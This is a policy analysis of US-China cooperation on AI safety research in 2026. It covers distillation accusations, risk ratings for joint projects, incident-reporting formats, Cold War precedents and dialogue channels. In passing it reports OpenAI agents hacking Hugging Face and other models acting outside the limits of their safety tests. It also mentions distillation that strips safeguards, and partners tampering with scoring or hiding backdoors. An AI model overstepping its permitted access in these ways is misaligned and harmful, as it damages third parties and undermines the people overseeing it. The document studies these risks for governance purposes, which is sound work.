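On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The title of their joint advisory includes the words "industrial-scale". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024,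 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) describes allegations that the companies sent requests by several routes to get around access restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Anthropic has made similar complaints, and also reports fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

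The White House had already accused China of such campaigns in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He added that distillation can remove the guardrails that keep a model politically neutral. Safeguards against misuse could disappear in the same way, because a model that learns chemistry from another model's answers doesn't necessarily learn when to refuse.

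China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique and that American companies use it too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Both points are true, but they don't answer the allegation that Chinese companies evaded access restrictions. However, much of the evidence presumably comes from account records held by American competitors of the accused companies.

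The Chinese government's role is less clear. According to CyberScoop, the agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. The scale is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but much weaker evidence that the government planned it.

A ban on joint research wouldn't stop distillation, since the attacks Anthropic describes were on models that any customer can use. But a joint safety test could give a rival more material. If the testers ask 10,000 questions and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the partner receives 10 million tokens, very little compared with the alleged billions. A test of AI agents with 100 tasks, ten attempts at each, and the million-token limit that CAISI allowed on some tasks could produce a billion. Much of that text might be repetitive, but it might also come from a version without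 safeguards, which ordinary customers never see.

### Military use, state pressure and surveillance

The American agencies also claim that distillation strengthens China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of leading American models.

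Safety research can have military uses. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably would help a hospital, but also an army that wants dependable drones. If the researchers publish the method, the army can read about it whether or not the paper had a foreign co-author. The military argument against joint research is therefore strongest for things that researchers share but don't publish, such as practical skills, test tasks and access to models.

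Chinese researchers may also have to share what they learn with their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so even an honest researcher in Shanghai may be unable to refuse a request for a foreign colleague's unpublished data. Background checks for untrustworthy people don't solve this problem, because the law applies to everyone. It isn't publicly known how often Chinese agencies ask academics for such information. Chinese partners also have some reason to worry about the US government, which in June 2026 took only hours to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

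Some people object to joint research because it may help a government monitor or persecute its citizens, even if no secrets leak. In 2018 a computer scientist at Curtin University in Australia co-authored a paper with researchers in China on distinguishing the faces of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a partnership with the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, which the US government had sanctioned for its alleged role in repression in Xinjiang.

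AI ethics research can cause this problem too. Suppose a team finds that a face-recognition system makes more errors with Uyghur faces than with Han Chinese ones, and publishes a fix. In many places the fix would make the system fairer, but in Xinjiang it could help the police track Uyghurs more accurately. This risk is a strong reason to refuse particular partners and projects, but not to refuse all research with China. A study of what pensioners in Chengdu think about care robots, for example, is unlikely to help the police.

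### Unverifiable promises and the charge of containment

Even harmless research may achieve little if it leads only to promises that nobody can check. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that any Chinese commitments on AI would be impossible to verify, unlike Soviet commitments on nuclear weapons. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

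A promise the two presidents made two months later is a good example. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. After a missile strike, however, a foreign observer can hardly tell whether a person or a computer chose the target. If one country secretly broke the promise, the country that kept it might react more slowly in a war.

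Sacks's argument is a good reason not to rely on promises alone, but also to research verification, which could eventually make promises easier to check. He could reply that this research might take years and that China could use the talks to stall.

Chinese officials and state media accuse Americans of using safety to contain China's technology. In an essay that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules apply to its own companies too, the Associated Press reports.

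The charge has some basis. Amodei openly wants to slow China's progress, and even an equal speed limit on both countries would preserve the American lead. If both halved their pace, China would need about 16 months to reach today's American level, instead of the eight that CAISI estimates. But a proposal can favour the United States and still reduce a real danger. Amodei wants American companies to slow down too, and China's own standards committee warns that people could lose control of AI.

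### Four risks, four areas of research

How serious these objections are depends on what the partners work on. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks of joint research on AI safety:

- **Advancing the frontier.** The research could make the world's most capable AI systems more capable still, including at dangerous tasks.
- **Helping a rival more than oneself.** The country that is behind may learn more from the project than the country that is ahead.
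- **Exposing sensitive information.** To study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, researchers may have to explain how the grid works.
- **Giving an opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse a model or computers that it received for the project.

They then assess four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools. The table summarizes their ratings and reasons.

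| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it mostly confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve it | Minimal: partners can restrict checks to properties that both already know | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of the hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
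| Protocols | Minimal: partners write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can keep to what both sides know | Minimal: they can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though a country may push standards that favour it |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also help other AI research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, but partners may notice | Moderate: shared systems may reveal details of national ones | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
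| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate: methods for drawing out a model's abilities have a small effect | Minimal to moderate: a rival learns those methods | Moderate: tests for weapons and cyberattacks need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a partner could misuse a model, though probably not unnoticed |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is less challenging on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, but they don't advise against any of the four. Some of the risks are also manageable. For example, a backdoor in a verification tool is harder to hide if partners publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws.

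The ratings rest on the judgement of 22 experts, who reasoned from examples and didn't measure how often past projects had leaked secrets or helped a rival. No rating is higher than "moderate", but a more suspicious official could accept the ranking and still consider all four areas too dangerous. One of the two lead authors, Saad Siddiqui, works at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and may be more open to cooperation than most security officials.

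The experts also didn't weigh the benefits of each area, so the ranking is a poor guide to what governments should fund. Protocols are low-risk partly because they contain little that is new. For example, an agreement between two countries on a date format for incident reports carries no risk but has almost no benefit. A joint test of whether an AI model helps users make biological weapons would be far riskier, but it might also prevent a catastrophe.

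Each area is also broad. A test for gender bias and a test for hacking are both evaluations, but only the hacking test is likely to involve secret knowledge. The four questions are therefore more useful for judging a particular project than a whole field.

### A common format for incident reports

A common format for reporting AI incidents could soon have a practical use. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed to an alert system later that month. In the Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says both sides must recognize shared vulnerabilities for such a system but don't need to trust each other first. He suggests agreeing on how to classify incidents,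 whom to contact and what to do in an emergency.

Reports in this format could state what kind of system was involved, what it did, whether anyone had told it to, who was affected, and whether the incident was over. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A report could describe that incident in a few lines without explaining how the agents got in.

Such a report would hardly advance the frontier, because it contains no method for building a better model, though it might help a rival slightly by showing what agents can do. The main danger is exposing sensitive information. If a report names the software flaw that the agents used, the recipient could use it to attack other organizations that haven't fixed it. The format should therefore keep such details out of the first alert and let the reporting country decide when to share them.

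Reports give the recipient no access to anyone's computers, so they create little opportunity for technical sabotage. But governments could lie in them. For example, a country whose own hackers had attacked a foreign bank might claim that an AI agent had acted without orders. To check such a claim, investigators would need records of what the agent did. Sharing those records could reduce false reports, but it would also reveal more about the system.

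The format could also avoid some disputes over definitions by using factual questions instead of labels. Chinese and American experts may disagree about whether a chatbot helping a terrorist counts as "loss of control", but they could probably agree on whether a person had asked it for help.

An alert is useful only if somebody receives it, and in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore adds that the planned system doesn't involve private companies. This is a serious gap, because the company running a model will usually be the first to notice a problem.

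### A joint test of cyberattack ability

A joint test of cyberattack ability looks much worse on the same four questions. For example, American and Chinese institutes might want to find out whether a leading American model can break into a power company's network.

The test wouldn't advance the frontier much, although developers might later train their models to do well on it. It could help China more than the United States, because the American testers would have to show their partners how to get the best results from the model. Such methods can be as simple as telling the model to "think step by step." Bucknall and colleagues point out that this instruction once improved models' results on many tasks, and that some developers have since built it into their products. The Chinese institute might also keep records of successful attacks, which could serve as training data for a Chinese model.

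A realistic test would also expose sensitive information, since the mock network has to resemble a real one. The results might reveal which attacks American defenders can't detect. As for sabotage, a partner with access to a model without safeguards could use it in a real attack, or tamper with the scoring so that its own models look safer in later tests.

Technology may eventually reduce these risks. Early experiments suggest that evaluators can run tests in a sealed computing environment that keeps the test data private. But both countries would first have to trust the environment, and someone would still need to see enough of the results to interpret them.

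For now, the two countries could work on testing standards and leave the actual tests to each side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They could agree, for example, on how many failed attempts they need before they call an attack unlikely. If a model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is:

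(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. For 20 failures in a row, the success rate that gives the same chance is 14%, and for 60 it is about 5%. Two institutes could agree on a minimum of 60 attempts without revealing anything about a power grid or a model. This would be a protocol project, with far lower risks than a joint test. But each country would still have to trust the results the other reports.

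### Topics that appear in both countries' documents

A project can be safe and still fail because one government doesn't care about it. Unlike Bucknall and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues studied this problem in May 2025, looking for topics that already interested both countries. They compared 44 documents they had collected in April 2024, marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways to govern AI, and sorted the passages using categories adapted from a Georgetown University list. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if it mostly disagreed.

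| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency towards users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, controls on inputs such as chips and data, liability, pilot projects |

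The two countries agree more about what can go wrong than about what to do. Both worry, for example, that users know too little about AI systems, but they overlap only weakly on making developers disclose information. They can also differ greatly on a topic where their overlap is rated moderate. A Chinese test of AI models included hazardous chemicals, but classified them as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were asking whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon than the internet already does, which a test for forbidden content can't measure.

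Based on these results, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend four kinds of talks. Governments could discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies could work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, as long as they avoid national security. Companies could cooperate on labelling AI-generated content, and Track II dialogues could discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI systems.

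Both studies support joint work on commercial safety standards, which would be a low-risk protocol project on a topic that interests both countries. They also support work on identifying AI-generated images and text, which Bucknall and colleagues count as a form of verification. The studies are harder to reconcile on dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss how to test for these, but partners are most likely to expose secrets when working on such tests. Governments can reduce that risk by discussing which dangers to test for and which results would be alarming, without sharing the tests.

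The document study has no category for verification of international agreements, understandably, because the team chose documents written for domestic audiences. The study therefore can't show whether either government wants to work on verification. It has no category for incident reporting either, and it rates the closest one, information disclosure, as weak. The two governments agreed on an alert system anyway, so a weak rating doesn't rule out agreement on a topic.

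The American results depend heavily on one administration, since 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive branch documents. The Chinese documents are out of date on some points. In 2024 the team found only some evidence of Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but the 2026 version of China's safety framework covers both. Siddiqui was a lead author of both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

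### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union shared some safety technology even while they aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. In the early 1960s the Americans gave the Soviets the basic design of permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters the right code. Sharing it served American interests, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

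By the 1990s, the locks had become more complex. When China asked for help with them, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons. Both countries would still have gained from safer Chinese weapons, but the United States could no longer easily share the locks without also sharing weapons secrets.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 involved much closer contact. In 1974 the two countries had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials thought seismic estimates of Soviet explosions made from a distance were uncertain by a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300. In August 1988 Soviet scientists helped measure an explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site in what is now Kazakhstan. The two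 governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

Rivals have also limited what inspectors can learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, countries could fly over each other's territory only in unarmed aircraft with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A similar limit might work for AI, with inspectors confirming how much computing power a data centre had used without seeing the model it trained. But countries can leave such arrangements, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

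These precedents are less encouraging for AI because some methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't make it more powerful. Chinese testers who question an American model for weeks can also use its answers to train their own, while Soviet scientists could measure an explosion in Nevada without acquiring an American bomb.

Tests of AI are also harder to interpret than nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion has a single yield, and it shakes the ground far beyond the test site. A model has thousands of abilities, some of which may appear only with the right instructions, and it may change with the next update. Sacks probably goes too far when he says that verification is impossible, because training a very large model requires a lot of chips and electricity. But an inspector can't work out what a model can do from how much power a data centre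 uses.

Finally, governments owned the nuclear weapons and could decide what to share, but private companies build most advanced AI systems and have commercial secrets to protect from both competitors and foreign states.

The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear locks may be protection against theft of a model's weights. Both governments have reason to want this, because criminals could use a powerful stolen Chinese model against Americans, or a stolen American one against people in China. Better protection doesn't make a model more capable, and countries could agree on general standards while keeping their own security arrangements secret. Their spy agencies might object, though, because the standards would also make it harder to steal each other's models.

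## Research channels that remain open

American and Chinese experts already have several channels through which they could discuss standards for protecting model weights. The table compares five of the best known. They have survived years of political tension, but they mostly produce statements and reviews of existing evidence, and hardly any experiments.

| Channel | Who takes part | Who pays or hosts | What it produces | Main limit |
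|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Prominent AI scientists from China and the West | Private donors, through the Safe AI Forum | Joint statements | Nobody has to act on them |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Nearly 40 policy and security experts | The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation | The glossary and short reports | Participants can't commit their governments |
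| Singapore Consensus | 88 signatories from 11 countries | Singapore's government | A list of research priorities | It comes with no money for the research |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, plus advisers whom governments nominate | The British government | A yearly review of the evidence | It depends on what others have published |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve as individuals | The United Nations | A yearly summary of the evidence | It leaves out military AI, and the United States opposes it |

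The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met in Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London since October 2023. Their best-known result is the March 2024 statement from the Beijing meeting, which sets out five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

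The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the red line on cyberattacks and perhaps crossed it. It is hard to tell because the statement doesn't define how much damage counts as serious, and no organization is responsible for deciding. To turn the red line into a test, scientists from both countries would have to agree on tasks, a threshold, and who may see the results. That would be joint research, but the dialogues don't appear to have published any.

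The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue deals more with military and security questions. It has held twelve rounds since October 2019, about two a year. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, founded the Tsinghua centre that takes part, and several of the American participants have also held high office. Participants can discuss what each navy would do if the other's autonomous drone sank a fishing boat, which serving officers would find hard to discuss frankly. But participants can't share classified information, and they can only pass on what they have heard to their governments.

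The Singapore Consensus came out of a one-day conference in April 2025. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document sorts research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release, and it identifies areas where even competitors would gain from sharing results. It is a useful map of the field, but priorities are much easier to agree on than a budget or a method.

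The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and a British government team supports the writers. It reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. The United States and China both supported the first full edition, in January 2025. Britain, China and the European Union backed the second, in February 2026, but the United States declined to, as Bengio confirmed to TIME magazine. American scientists still contributed, so the evidence was probably not much worse. The lack of US endorsement mainly makes the report easier for American officials to ignore.

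The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two members are American and two are Chinese, the most the rules allow for any nationality. The panel and the International AI Safety Report both summarize evidence rather than produce it, so neither can find out what a secret model can do or fill a gap that researchers have left.

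The five channels also depend on some of the same people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, is the first-named author of the Singapore Consensus, and attended the July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai. Andrew Yao, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, also attended the dialogue. These people can carry ideas between meetings, but the overlap makes the five documents weaker evidence of wide agreement than if they had come from separate groups.

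### Meetings, statements and joint papers

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues in an essay for China Focus that US-China cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, even as cooperation on policy broke down. Mengye Ren gave the opposite impression when he told The Wire China that he sees very few such collaborations, if any.

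Li and Ren mostly mean different things by research cooperation. Li defines it as the joint production of technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and risk assessments. His evidence is mainly dialogues, the glossary, the Singapore Consensus, and a March 2026 workshop where researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Fudan University compared how their countries regulate advanced AI. Ren, a machine-learning researcher, presumably means running experiments and writing papers together, which the meetings Li cites don't require.

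Bibliometric studies don't capture this difference well either. If a database lists all 88 signatories of the Singapore Consensus as authors, it will count the document as one joint paper. A count of co-author pairs would record 88 × 87 ÷ 2, or 3,828, new connections, although many of those pairs may never have exchanged an email. Either number would be weak evidence of how much work the signatories did together.

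Li's examples include some joint research. The Carnegie Endowment and Beijing-based Concordia AI wrote a report on international scientific assessments of AI risk in August 2024, and another with Oxford researchers in March 2025 on AI safety as a global public good. Writing such a report requires sustained work with a partner, but it doesn't require access to a model, a visa for a doctoral student or a federal grant. Governance research may have survived because it needs fewer of the things that governments restrict.

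But Li doesn't show that cooperation intensified. To show that, he would have to compare the periods before and after January 2025. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met three times in the fifteen months before Trump's return and only twice in at least the next fourteen. The first Carnegie-Concordia report and the first edition of the glossary also came out before January 2025. The evidence does support the claim that these channels kept going when official ones didn't.

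Li may be more optimistic because he has worked for the China-US programme of the Fudan Development Institute, which published the account of the March workshop that he cites. Ren's remark is only a personal observation, although the falling share of joint US-China papers partly supports it.

A better test would be to count joint US-China papers on AI governance and on technical safety for each year from 2022 to 2026, leaving out statements and conference summaries. If governance papers rose while technical papers fell, Li and Ren could both be right.

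Li argues that research cooperation was resilient because both countries face the same technical risks, no scientific body for AI compares with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the researchers know each other through places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Private donors also paid for much of the work, so, unlike climate cooperation between the two countries, it didn't need a president's support.

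The argument about personal networks is probably the strongest. A private grant can keep a dialogue going when a government loses interest, but it can't protect a professor whose university fears losing federal money. The UN panel now exists to fill part of the gap left by the missing scientific body, though it is too new to judge.

### The official talks in 2026

Li wrote that no official US-China framework for AI cooperation had followed the leaders' meeting in October 2025 and that none might emerge during the Trump administration. But within months, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In July, Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments had announced few details.

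The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it as part of their trade consultations, according to a statement by China's Commerce Ministry in 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks in 2024.

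The advantage of putting AI into the trade talks is that He and Bessent meet often and have their presidents' attention. But a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt the talks on AI. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the same article, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chips, and thinks both sides may want to start with something relatively easy.

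The two presidents apparently did not sign a joint text on AI in September, but what they agreed is in writing. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next meeting was to take place by November. An article in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) describes the same three points, so the two sides seem to agree on what they announced.

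The United States and China left out most of the details. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. People close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short, so the two sides planned to deal with specifics in November.

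The account 玉渊谭天 lists fairly practical open questions in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The Chinese and US governments would need to decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. The last question is the hardest, because neither government can punish the other without putting the channel at risk.

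Both countries would have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. A reporting channel is easier to keep going when each side expects to learn something from it.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US expected to exchange testing practices with China, according to prepared remarks reported by The Straits Times. For safety researchers, this was the most promising news of the year, but China doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

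Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It contains nothing about testing practices, the incident channel or military limits. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which may or may not cover AI.

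The American side reported much more. Trump told journalists on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ found no details on what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent announced the agreement on humans in military decisions the same day, but according to VOA, it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks.

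Bessent's own description, which AsiaOne quotes, was also inconsistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". An AI system that chose a supply truck's route on its own would break the first version of the rule but comply with the second, because the decision is military but minor. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

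Only the September AI session has clearly taken place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed a second session for 27 November. By early December it was unclear whether that session had gone ahead, and no results seemed to be public. There was also no sign of a meeting between the scientists who test AI models for the two governments. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

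### What a third country can host

When researchers from two rival countries can't easily meet in either one, a third country can provide a venue, visas and an agenda that neither side wrote. Singapore did this well in April 2025. It held its conference the same week that a large machine-learning conference brought many researchers to the city, which saved them a trip and made their attendance less conspicuous. The participants signed the Consensus as individuals, so no government had to approve the wording.

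Singapore could also do technical work that the United States and China can't easily do themselves. For example, its AI safety institute could run both countries' private test tasks on a model with public weights and measure how much the tests overlap, without showing either country the other's tasks. Both would have to trust Singapore to keep the tasks secret, but that is easier than trusting each other.

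Such a test wouldn't be very expensive. With 1,000 tasks, ten attempts at each and half a million tokens per attempt, the model would process 5 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Singapore would need much more money for experienced staff and for research that requires training large models repeatedly. The Consensus lists many problems of that kind, but Singapore can't pay for all that research on behalf of two much larger countries.

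Access to the models is a more serious limit. The American order of June 2026 cut off all foreign nationals, including Singaporeans, from two of Anthropic's models. If the US government thought that Singapore might pass test results to China, it could ask American companies to withhold their next models too. Singapore's institute would then be limited to models that anyone can download, which are usually not the most capable.

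Participants who meet abroad are also bound by their own countries' laws. American rules on controlled source code and Chinese rules on important data still apply at a meeting in Singapore.

The host may come under pressure from both sides. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule covers chips, not research meetings, but a Singaporean university that gives Chinese partners remote access to its computers for a safety experiment might have to prove that it isn't helping them evade the controls.

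China has shown that it will also protect its interests in Singapore. In January 2026, its Commerce Ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese researchers there might reasonably conclude that Beijing would take an interest in what they share with Americans.

Other countries could take on some of this work. Australia and China agreed in November 2026 to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, 聯合新聞網 reports. Australia belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so it could discuss the network's published methods with Chinese officials and pass their criticism back to the network. That would give China some indirect say in how other countries test AI, though Australia would have to avoid sharing its allies' confidential results.

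Countries with less money and expertise could gain from being hosts as well. Li suggests that American and Chinese researchers jointly help governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America develop their own expertise in AI governance. A joint course for regulators in Nairobi, for example, would involve few secrets. But the project would fail if each power used it to recruit customers for its own models.

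### Why findings may not reach governments

Even when a channel produces something useful, officials may never use it. Li says this happens in Washington because two professional communities read different reports and go to different meetings. Private foundations interested in AI safety pay for most of the dialogues. The think tanks that brief Congress on China get more of their money from government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and they concentrate on keeping the United States ahead.

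Li's account seems broadly right, but the groups overlap more than it suggests. Colin Kahl and Ryan Hass wrote about the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in April 2024. Kahl had run policy at the Pentagon until 2023, and Hass had worked on China in the Obama White House. Both served Democratic presidents. A dialogue full of former officials has the most influence when their party is in power, so part of the gap in 2026 may come from the change of government.

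Security clearances are also a practical obstacle. Applicants for an American clearance have to report close contacts with foreigners, so a researcher who has spent ten years getting to know Chinese scientists may wait longer for approval than one who has never met any. The people who know most about Chinese AI safety could therefore find it especially hard to get jobs where that knowledge would matter. Li's best example of such a move is Jade Leung, who went from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI to OpenAI and then to the British AI safety institute, but she works for the British government, not the American one.

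In China, researchers are often closer to the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who helped write the Singapore Consensus, has chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance. Ideas that such researchers bring home may reach a ministry quickly. But foreign partners can't always tell whether these researchers are giving their own opinion or the government's, and American officials may dismiss a joint report for that reason.

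It is hard to find a case where a dialogue clearly changed policy. Kahl and Hass's article appeared a few weeks before the Geneva talks of May 2024, but Biden and Xi had already agreed to those talks the previous November. A more promising case is China's AI safety framework, whose 2026 version covers self-copying and power-seeking by AI systems, both of which were among the red lines from the Beijing meeting two years earlier. The scientists at that meeting may have influenced the framework, but its drafters could also have taken the idea of self-copying from research that Chinese laboratories had already published.

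Li proposes to close the gap by setting up regular contact between the dialogues and both countries' standards bodies, hiring more people who have taken part in the dialogues, and briefing politicians. Regular contact would be the easiest to try. One person at NIST and one at TC260 could each receive new definitions and test proposals and say within three months whether they could use them. The researchers would then at least learn why officials had rejected an idea. But an American official might hesitate to accept this job because the government's AI plan of July 2025 told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

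Li also thinks Washington should see these dialogues as "intelligence, not concession". Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, made a similar case for official talks at an event Chow covered, saying they help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may well persuade a sceptical member of Congress, but Chinese participants can read it too. China's counter-espionage law is broad, so a scientist who talks frankly at a meeting that Americans describe as a source of intelligence takes a considerable risk.
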